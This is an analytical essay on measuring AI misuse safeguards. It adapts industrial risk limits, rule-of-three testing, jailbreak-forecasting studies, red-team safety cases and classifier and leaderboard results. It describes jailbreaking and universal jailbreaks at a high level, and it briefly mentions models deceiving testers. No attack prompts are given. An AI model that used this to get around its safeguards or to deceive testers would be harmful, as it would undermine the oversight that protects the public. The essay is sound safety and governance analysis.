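Defenders of the layered approach accept that a model can still be misused. ARI argues that complex systems always have weaknesses, and that effective security makes an attack so difficult, expensive or risky that most people either don't try or fail. When someone does succeed, the company should learn from it quickly and repair the safeguards. On this view, the fact that someone eventually got past the layers is not a reason to reject them.

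This is a good argument that imperfect layers are worth having, but it is less reassuring about catastrophic misuse. ARI accepts that the most determined attackers will persist, and they are the people most likely to carry out a biological attack. It also acknowledges that extra layers make an attack harder and more expensive but don't raise the risk of punishment. Someone prepared to spend months and a good deal of money on a weapon may not be put off by a few more weeks of work.

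Defenders of layered safeguards can answer that even determined people make mistakes. The more often they have to try, the more chances a provider has to notice them. A weapons project also needs many answers over a long period, so fixing a safeguard halfway through could still stop it. This is plausible for a hosted model with good monitoring. But in the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cited some evidence that circumventing safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to developing and maintaining them.

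If no safeguards are perfect, a developer can release a dangerous model with imperfect ones, restrict who can use it, or withhold it. A developer that wants to release it more widely needs to show how much misuse all the layers of safeguards together fail to stop, including misuse that exploits weaknesses the layers share.

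## Tolerable risk: numerical limits and the testing needed to meet them

A developer that knows how much misuse gets past all its safeguards still has to decide whether that amount is too much. Regulators of chemical plants, airliners and flood defenses face the same kind of decision, and many use a numerical limit. They set a maximum probability for a given level of harm, and the maximum is lower for greater harm. A risk within the limit is called tolerable. Such a limit applies to the harm that remains rather than to the percentage removed, and a working chemical plant can meet it, though it could not meet a requirement of zero failures.

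### As low as reasonably practicable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). In the top region, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity has to change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the bottom region, the risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for more precautions. In the middle region, people may accept a risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For a member of the public, HSE puts the upper boundary at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year and the lower one at 1 in a million.

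The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that a mine owner could refuse a precaution as not "reasonably practicable" only if there was a "gross disproportion" between its cost and the risk it would remove. A company must therefore adopt some precautions that cost more than their benefit is worth. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (2023), spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would clearly be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly would not.

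Less obvious cases need arithmetic. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites and since withdrawn, valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that a company could refuse a precaution only if it cost more than ten times its benefit. Suppose a new filter would reduce the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by 1 in 1,000, which saves one life a year on average. If the filter cost £10 million a year, about six times its benefit, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the developer would still have to install it under the factor of ten. If it cost £20 million a year, about 12 times its benefit, the developer could refuse.

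The ALARP rule sets the point at which a company can stop reducing risk, which harm reduction alone could not do. A company whose safeguard stops 95% of attempts has to go on to 99% unless the extra cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If the remaining risk is in the top region after that, the company should not release the model. But HSE says that ALARP "does not represent zero risk", and that harm will sometimes occur even when a company has done everything it should.

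### Frequency-number curves

Limits on individual risk don't account for how many people might die at once. Suppose a plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbors to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per year. It might kill one neighbor every ten years, or it might kill all 10,000 once in 100,000 years. Each neighbor's risk is the same in both cases, but most people would not regard the two cases as equally safe.

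Regulators deal with this by drawing a frequency-number curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the curve gives the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N people or more. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's curve should stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

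Here C is the highest tolerable frequency of events that kill at least one person, and α determines how steeply the limit falls as the number of deaths rises.

HSE published only one point on such a line. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's guidance for inspectors assumed a line through that point with an α of 1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a C of 1 in 1,000 and an α of 2, so such an accident must be 100 times less likely.

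The table gives the yearly limits that follow from these two lines.

| Deaths in one event | British line (α = 1) | Dutch line (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 250 million |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

With either line, a regulator can judge frequent small accidents and rare large ones by one standard. TU Delft compares a system that fails once in 100 years and kills one person with a system that fails once in 10,000 years and kills 100. Each system kills an average of 0.01 people a year. Both are exactly at the limit on the British line. On the Dutch line, the small accident is ten times too frequent and the large one 1,000 times.

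Experts disagree about whether large accidents deserve this extra weight. The textbook's reason is that the public may care more about 1,000 deaths in one explosion than about 1,000 deaths in separate traffic accidents, but a traffic death matters just as much to the person who dies. HSE told its inspectors that recent research had questioned the extra weight, and that they should use the average number of deaths per year instead. A stronger argument for a steep line is that a very large disaster causes harm not counted in its death toll, for example by overwhelming the hospitals that would have treated other patients.

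A steep line is hard to use when harms are heavy-tailed. If α is 1.1 in the earlier formula for attack size, an attack ten times as large is only about 13 times rarer, while the Dutch limit becomes 100 times stricter. The risk must then exceed the limit at some size, however small it is for minor attacks. The Dutch limit for 100,000 deaths, 1 in 10 trillion per year, is also far below any probability anyone could estimate. *Societal risk criteria*, an article by the consultancy Risktec, describes national limits that differ by a factor of more than 100 and questions the merits of one as restrictive as the Dutch line.

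Neither country has treated its line as absolute. Dutch authorities may approve a plant above the line if they justify the decision. In Britain, HSE told inspectors not to force a company to reduce a risk when the only concern was the possible number of deaths in one accident.

### Sexual deepfakes on a scale of deaths

A frequency-number curve counts deaths, so a nudification tool could produce millions of sexual deepfakes without appearing on it, unless a victim took her own life. Counting victims instead would not help much, because most events would have a single victim and the Dutch line would allow only one such event every 1,000 years, which is close to requiring zero failures. A regulator could allow 1,000 events a year instead, but the curve would then add nothing to a simple cap on the yearly number of victims.

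The limit on each person's risk is easier to adapt. If two pupils in a school of 1,000 become victims in a year, the average pupil's risk is 1 in 500. If both are among the school's 500 girls, the average girl's risk is 1 in 250. A regulator could set a maximum for this risk and require providers to reduce it further where reasonably practicable. It would have to assess girls separately, because the school average is only half their risk. HSE makes a similar point about hazards that pose a low average risk but may unfairly affect vulnerable groups, such as the young.

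HSE already has some limits that don't refer to deaths. They cap the amount of a hazardous substance that employees may breathe in at work. For some of the most harmful substances, an employer must stay below the maximum and then reduce exposure as far below it as is reasonably practicable. The equivalent for an image generator would be a maximum leakage rate and a duty to reduce the rate further where possible.

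HSE's reasoning also depends on benefits, since people tolerate a risk to gain something. A sexual deepfake has no benefit that could justify it, but society might tolerate an image editor that occasionally produces one if millions of people use the editor for other purposes. Even then, a low rate may not be enough. In the late 1990s, the average chance of being killed by domestic gas in Great Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million per year, low enough to count as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action, because people were particularly concerned about landlords who skipped simple safety checks to save money. By the same reasoning, a provider that left out a cheap and effective filter could not excuse itself by pointing to a low rate of abuse.

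A regulator that put deepfakes and deaths on one graph would have to decide how many deepfakes are as bad as one death. HSE found no generally agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, and weighing a death against 10,000 sexual deepfakes would be even harder. Regulators can use the same method for both types of misuse, but they need a separate limit for each.

### Numerical limits for AI

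*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was an early proposal to apply such limits to AI. A company might state, for instance, that its model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Severity need not be measured in deaths, and one of the paper's examples of a harmful event is the creation of a deepfake.

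Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which are abilities that require the company to add safeguards once a model has them, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but how dangerous an ability is depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is too much, then trace the steps from an ability to the harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The company would use that level as its capability threshold and rely mainly on it when deciding whether to release a model.

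They also argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company with an expensive model ready for release to decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. If a company measures the risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks in the same unit, it can also tell when it is spending heavily on one and neglecting the other.

The European Union adopted part of this idea in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to judge their models and decide whether to proceed. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the criteria must be measurable, based on a model's capabilities and set in advance, but each company chooses the level of risk it considers acceptable. A company therefore can't raise its limit when a finished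 model exceeds it, but it can choose a high limit at the start. Since the criteria concern capabilities, it may also be able to meet them without stating a probability.

Companies that sign the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) accept that they will often need to assess risks with methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

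The developers' own policies contain few numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25% in 2025 for how well they defined the risk they would tolerate. None of the developers paired a level of harm with a probability. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI's casualty threshold also lacked a probability.

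Stelling and colleagues also found no developer with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries is close to such a standard, but it covers only a fixed set of questions. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, but did not propose a figure.

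A company that states no limit still accepts some risk when it chooses its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily judge how much risk the company accepts or notice when it starts to accept more. Their scores cover only published commitments, and some companies may use figures internally that they don't disclose.

### If the probabilities are guesses

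An obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. US aviation authorities say that failures which would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers estimating whether a design meets that limit can use long records of how engines and other parts fail. No such records exist for AI-assisted biological attacks. Even the middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

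Koessler and colleagues agree that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and add that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They respond that a limit should inform a decision without determining it, and should be given more weight as the estimates improve. HSE similarly treats its own limits as guidelines for people to apply with common sense.

Rough estimates can still be useful if they all fall on the same side of the limit. If the limit for such an outbreak were 1 in 10,000 per year, a forecaster who estimated 0.005% would find the risk tolerable, while one who estimated 1% would find it 100 times too high. The decision would depend on whom the company asked. But if the limit were 1 in 10 million, as on the British line for 100,000 deaths, even the lower estimate would be 500 times too high, so the disagreement would not affect the decision.

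A developer can't apply that second result directly to its model. The forecasts cover human-caused outbreaks of every kind, including laboratory accidents, while HSE wrote its criterion for a single industrial site. The developer would need to estimate how much its own model adds to the risk, which is harder. The comparison mainly suggests that the world already faces a risk of pandemics far higher than a regulator would accept from one industrial site.

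A board that releases a model because "the risk is low" is still guessing at a probability, but without a stated number, nobody outside the company can challenge the guess. Readers may mistake a published figure such as 0.01% for a measurement. A company can make this less likely by publishing the range of its estimates and saying who made them.

### The rule of three

Testers can measure some of the quantities that go into a risk estimate. Suppose a developer wants to keep the chance of a particular attack below 1 in 10,000 per year. It estimates that 100 people a year will seriously seek its model's help, and that each person who gets help has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the attack. If ℓ is again the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, the yearly chance of an attack is about

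$$100 \times \ell \times \frac{1}{100} = \ell$$

The developer therefore needs a leakage rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. The other two numbers remain estimates, but the developer can test whether its safeguards meet this limit.

If testers make n attempts and none succeeds, the leakage rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of ℓ, the earlier approximation puts the chance that all n attempts fail at about

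$$e^{-n\ell}$$

If n attempts to get past a safeguard all fail, statisticians usually rule out any success rate that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that result. At a success rate of p, the chance of n failures in a row is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This limit is called the rule of three. To show that leakage is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

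The table below also gives the time this would take if each attempt took an expert one hour and a working year had 2,000 hours. The last column assumes that the true leakage rate equals the limit.

| Limit on leakage | Clean attempts needed | Expert's time | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 1.5 weeks | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 months | almost 100% |
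| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15 years | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,500 years | 1% |

So even if 30,000 test attempts all fail, the safeguards could still let through about one in the next 10,000 real attempts. How much that matters depends on how often people try. At 100 serious attempts a year, reaching 10,000 would take a century. A popular image generator could face that many attempts at sexual deepfakes in a couple of hours, judging by the peak rate at which Grok produced sexualized images.

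If one attempt succeeds during testing, the developer needs about 47,000 attempts in total, with no further successes, to support the same claim. It would probably rather fix the weakness, but the earlier attempts tested the old safeguards, so strictly it should start again with the new ones. A developer that reruns only the successful attempt, sees it blocked and reports 30,000 attempts without a success has left that success out of its results. The attempts also have to be independent. If a program generates 30,000 prompts by rewording the same 300, the developer may learn little more than it would from 300 attempts.

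### What clean tests can't establish

Software engineers faced this problem long before current AI models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that life-critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, fails less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so even 1,000 copies running at once would need more than a century to complete that much testing. Engineers had hoped to avoid this by combining several versions of a program written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli argued that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently, and that proving it would also take an infeasible amount of testing. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rates of its layers of safeguards also assumes they fail independently, and would have the same difficulty proving it.

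Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on software reliability in London, similarly concluded in the same year that if a person has watched a program run for some time without failing, and has no other reason to trust it, there is only about an even chance that it will run that long again without failing. By the same reasoning, someone who begins with no view about a safeguard and then sees it stop 30,000 attempts should give it only about an even chance of stopping all of the next 30,000.

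People often have other reasons to trust a program, such as careful development or the good record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini thought this kind of evidence could support modest claims but not the most demanding ones. Aviation regulators still allow software on aircraft, and rely heavily on checks of how engineers designed and reviewed it. AI developers could offer similar evidence, but they have a much shorter record to draw on, and nobody can yet inspect a large model line by line as an engineer can inspect flight software.

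Deliberate misuse makes testing even less informative. The rule of three applies only if the tests are like a random sample of the attempts people will make after release. Unlike the bad weather that strains flight software, attackers search for the conditions that cause failure, and they tell each other what they find. If 30,000 attempts using known methods fail, those methods rarely work. But when someone later discovers a universal jailbreak, the leakage rate among people who use it may be close to 100%, even though the earlier measurement was accurate for the attempts it covered.

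Testers should search for weaknesses too. But then their attempts are no longer a random sample, so they can't use the rule of three to estimate a leakage rate from failed attempts.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer might be able to learn more from each test. An ordinary test records only whether a prompt succeeded. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that failed once might succeed in one of the next 1,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, estimated this chance for each prompt. If pᵢ is the chance that prompt i succeeds, the chance of at least one success when users send n prompts once each is

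$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

This is the formula used earlier for catastrophic misuse, except that the chance can now differ from one attempt to the next.

The more prompts people try, the more effective the best of them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that this increase follows a regular pattern. They took the ten prompts most likely to succeed in a small test and rescaled their chances of success to form a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extended the line to the larger number of prompts a model would receive after release. A developer can use this method to forecast a failure that never occurred in its tests.

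To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to get harmful information out of Anthropic's models. When they used 900 of the prompts to forecast how effective the best of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all such comparisons, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts in the test. They also found that the chance of at least one success could be high even when no single prompt worked often.

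A factor of ten is a large margin of error for a safety limit, so a developer that needs a rate below 1 in 10,000 would be wise to aim for a forecast of 1 in 100,000. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured only how likely a model was to produce one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The forecasts remained fairly accurate in a smaller experiment that counted a wider range of useful answers. The largest simulated release had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while companies' models handle billions of queries a day.

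The more serious limitation is that the simulated attackers did not adapt. All the prompts for a substance came from the same source, so the test prompts resembled those in the simulated release. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model. They also note that a developer who searches for failures may find some that are too rare to occur in practice. That concern is reasonable for accidents and casual misuse, but a determined attacker may be searching for the same rare failures.

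Jones and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use the method after release, updating its forecasts as real prompts come in. This would suit a hosted image generator, where people try to make sexual deepfakes often enough for the provider to check its forecasts. People who seriously seek help with a pathogen are much rarer, and the provider may not recognize them, so it might not learn that its forecast was wrong until someone has succeeded.

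## Adequate safeguards on hosted models: failure rates, attacker effort and safety cases

The provider of a hosted model can keep testing and repairing its safeguards after release, so it doesn't have to rely on a single forecast made beforehand. But it still has to decide what evidence justifies a release and what later evidence should make it intervene.

### Four ways to measure a safeguard

Developers often report the share of test requests that a safeguard blocks. For sexual deepfakes, a provider can use this figure to estimate how often casual users fail on their first try, if the test requests resemble real users' requests. The figure doesn't show whether those users then made the picture with another app. For catastrophic misuse, the bigger problem is that the figure is an average, so it can be high even if one method of getting past the safeguard always works.

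Testers can also record how long an expert needs to defeat the safeguard. Xander Davies leads the red team at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models. The red team attacks models' safeguards to find their weaknesses. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that on one model the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request.

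The time an expert needs to jailbreak a model is a poor guide to the effort needed to make sexual deepfakes, because a 15-year-old needs only a few minutes to use a method that someone else has posted on a forum. Someone who works full-time on a biological weapon for six months would spend only about 0.5% of that time on the jailbreak, even if it took five hours instead of ten minutes. A novice might need far longer than an expert, unless he too can find or buy a method that works.

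A simpler measure is whether anyone has found a universal jailbreak. This is informative about weapons projects that need many answers over several months. It is less informative about a skilled attacker who is stuck on a single step and would need only a narrow jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak is also all that someone needs to make sexual deepfakes. A finding of no universal jailbreaks means little without knowing who looked and for how long. Counting jailbreaks treats them all alike unless testers also grade their severity.

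The most ambitious measure is the estimated change in real-world risk. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research relies too heavily on fixed test sets and red-teaming, and should focus on uplift. For sexual deepfakes, the estimated change in risk from a single provider could be close to zero because so many other tools exist, even if that provider's users were humiliating thousands of women.

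For catastrophic misuse, the estimate depends on numbers that nobody can observe. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers models that raise the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also help them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. In another version, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The totals are close only because the second version implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic, compared with 1.4 million in the first.

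### The institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, describes a process that can combine several of these measures. The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom. For example, the provider of an image editor might state that its safeguards must prevent people without technical skill from making sexual images of real people who haven't consented.

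Next, the developer lists its safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep certain people from using the model, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time. The developer then gathers evidence from red-teaming, existing test sets and automated attacks that the safeguards work. The institute wants outsiders to collect some of this evidence or check it.

Fourth, the developer plans regular retesting, since people will find new jailbreaks after release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim it made at the start. The institute encourages developers to show their reasoning to outside reviewers and to publish a version without the sensitive details.

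The process works for sexual deepfakes as well as pathogens, but its strictness depends on the requirement the developer writes. In one of the institute's examples, safeguards "must prevent" users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Read literally, that requirement allows no failures. Testing can't establish that a safeguard never fails, so the developer has to replace "prevent" with a limit.

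### From red-team hours to expected deaths

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. It imagines a company whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The company wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The company is concerned with novices who have less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

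Experts on the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would make. Red-team members then try to get the model to answer them, and the company records how long each member spends and how many answers each member gets. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards).

The red team has to be at least as capable and motivated as the novices. The company therefore hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Red team members shouldn't own shares in the company, because a shareholder gains if the model passes. They may use any resource a novice could, including jailbreaks for sale online.

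Some safeguards, such as account bans, need separate tests. If the company kept banning its testers, they would have little time to look for jailbreaks. It therefore tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, while another team measures how long it takes to get around a ban. During testing, the company also repairs weaknesses more often than it would after release. It updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, because experts judge that a real novice could use no more than three answers a day. Without this rule, a tester who found a universal jailbreak could get the whole set of requests answered before the next repair.

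The company now knows how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, and an "uplift model" converts that time into risk. Let a be the number of attempts per year and D the average harm from a success. Some novices give up after a month and others persist for a year, so let f(t) describe how much time they are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance of success after spending time t. The yearly risk is

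$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

The company calculates R without its assistant and again with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Safeguards affect the result by slowing people down. If a novice uses Q answers per day, then r answers take r/Q days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards r times takes another E(r) days, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

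Here "pre" means the assistant without safeguards and "post" means the assistant with them. A novice who uses the assistant with safeguards for the longer period is as likely to succeed as one who uses the assistant without safeguards for the shorter period.

Clymer and colleagues leave most of the values to experts, so this example combines two of their figures (two weeks of progress to succeed and three answers a day) with invented numbers. Suppose a novice spends two days evading safeguards to get three answers, then a day using them. Each day of progress takes three days, so a novice who gives up after 30 days makes only ten days' progress, less than the two weeks needed to succeed.

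| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0 | 0.02% | 0 |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 360 days | 5% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |

With 100 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, expected deaths are 7.5 a year without the assistant, 114 with the unprotected assistant and 20 with the safeguarded one. The safeguards reduce the added deaths by 88%, from 106.5 a year to 12.5. The company may release the assistant if its limit is 20 added deaths a year, but not if the limit is 10. Four-fifths of the remaining added risk comes from the 5% of novices who will spend a year on the project.

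### Which inputs rest on judgment

The time needed to evade the safeguards is the only one of these inputs that comes mainly from testing the safeguards, and the company still has to extrapolate it from its red team to the public. Tests of the model's abilities help experts estimate how likely a novice is to succeed with an unprotected assistant and how many answers he could use each day. The number of attempts, the harm per success, the time novices will spend and their chances of success without the assistant all rest on expert judgment. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the added risk would be 25 deaths, and the company would exceed a limit of 20 even though its test results were the same.

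The uplift model also assumes that attempts are independent, that their number is fixed, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. This seems hard to do for the number of attempts. When Grok made it easy to undress women in photographs, many more people did it. Far fewer people want to cause mass death, but an assistant that made an attack look feasible might tempt some who would otherwise never try.

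A commenter on a related proposal, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, raised a similar objection. He suggested that attacks might multiply once they became profitable, and thought that asking experts directly about total damage would be more informative than multiplying estimates for each step. Direct questions avoid false precision, but a company that asks only for the total can't update it when its red team finds a faster way past the safeguards. With the uplift model, the company can change one input and recalculate. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" but still prefer an uncertain model to none. They also warn that very cautious inputs could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

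### When the risk rises after release

The imagined company follows three rules. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team working after release, when many more people will look for and share jailbreaks. If the forecast risk approaches the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made all the safeguards useless. The risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They assumed that the jailbreak wouldn't prompt more people to try, and the three-month result depends on example values. They accept that one month is too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats unsolved.

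A month would also be far too slow for sexual deepfakes, because each one takes seconds to make. At the peak rate one researcher counted for Grok, users would produce more than five million sexualized images in that time. An image generator's provider would need to respond within hours, and could do so more easily because it would see the abuse in its own traffic.

The company then combines its estimates into a safety case, where it must also argue that novices can't use the assistant to cause harm by some other route, that the safeguards will stay in place, and that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues supported the last claim partly by saying that the language models of early 2025 didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably. A company would need newer evidence to make that argument about a newer model.

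The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes two alternatives to relying on safeguards. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without them, or it can help society cope with the new capability, for example by securing power grids against cyberattacks.

### What developers count as sufficient

Google DeepMind's researchers have also proposed safety cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the goal of showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", either because the model lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards control it. The company's September 2025 safety framework similarly allows the release of a model with a dangerous ability once a governance body judges the safety case adequate. The framework does not give a probability at which risk becomes tolerable.

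OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability. Company leaders decide whether safeguards meet this standard, after advice from an internal safety group. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although it promises to announce this and to remain more protective than the competitor. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to revise its rules.

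Anthropic used to ask whether its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and promised to pause development if they were inadequate. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which let outsiders examine the company's reasoning but don't commit it to a maximum risk.

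Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that companies which judge risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together. They also found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in the companies' commitments. California's law gives developers a reason to use such phrases, because they face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to violate than a numerical one.

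Stelling and colleagues recommend paired thresholds. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a stated level of effectiveness. A company might promise, for example, that once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company will offer it only while a competent red team needs more than 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Outsiders could check that promise and argue that 500 hours is too low.

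### Classifiers and the people they block

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results for classifiers. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the company tested a model with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The company then challenged the public to get past the classifiers on eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants over about a week, four got answers to all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

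So a safeguard that stopped more than 95% of test attempts lasted less than a week against motivated people. The classifiers still had some value, since the participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total and Anthropic could have banned many of them in an ordinary product. But publishing only the 4.4% failure rate from testing would have given little warning of the challenge's outcome.

An earlier prototype had resisted thousands of hours of attacks but produced too many false positives to be practical. The version in the public challenge raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers attacked it for 1,700 hours without finding a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

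Even a system that refuses only 0.05% of requests will refuse 5,000 a day if people make 10 million. If only ten of those requests are serious attempts to get help with a weapon and the system catches all ten, then 499 out of every 500 refusals are false positives. Many will affect researchers whose work is close to the dangerous subjects, so a virologist will be refused more often than the average rate suggests. These refusals may be worth accepting to prevent an epidemic. But a system could stop every attack by refusing everything, so a company should report false positives alongside the attacks it stops.

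### A minimum for known attacks

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, launched a ranking of hosted models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,500 attacks on each model, drawing mostly on publicly known methods. They assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

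| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The costs assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that someone refused by one model can move to another. This displacement limits how much a careful company can achieve alone.

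Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard. A hosted model meets it if no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires close to zero failures, but only against a limited set of attacks that other companies already know how to stop. It is therefore achievable, and a company with weak safeguards has little excuse. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure.

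The safeguards could still have many undiscovered weaknesses despite the zeros in the table. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the rule of three. Timm and colleagues' methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so up to 300,000 combinations could still work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect to be more effective against the strongest safeguards.

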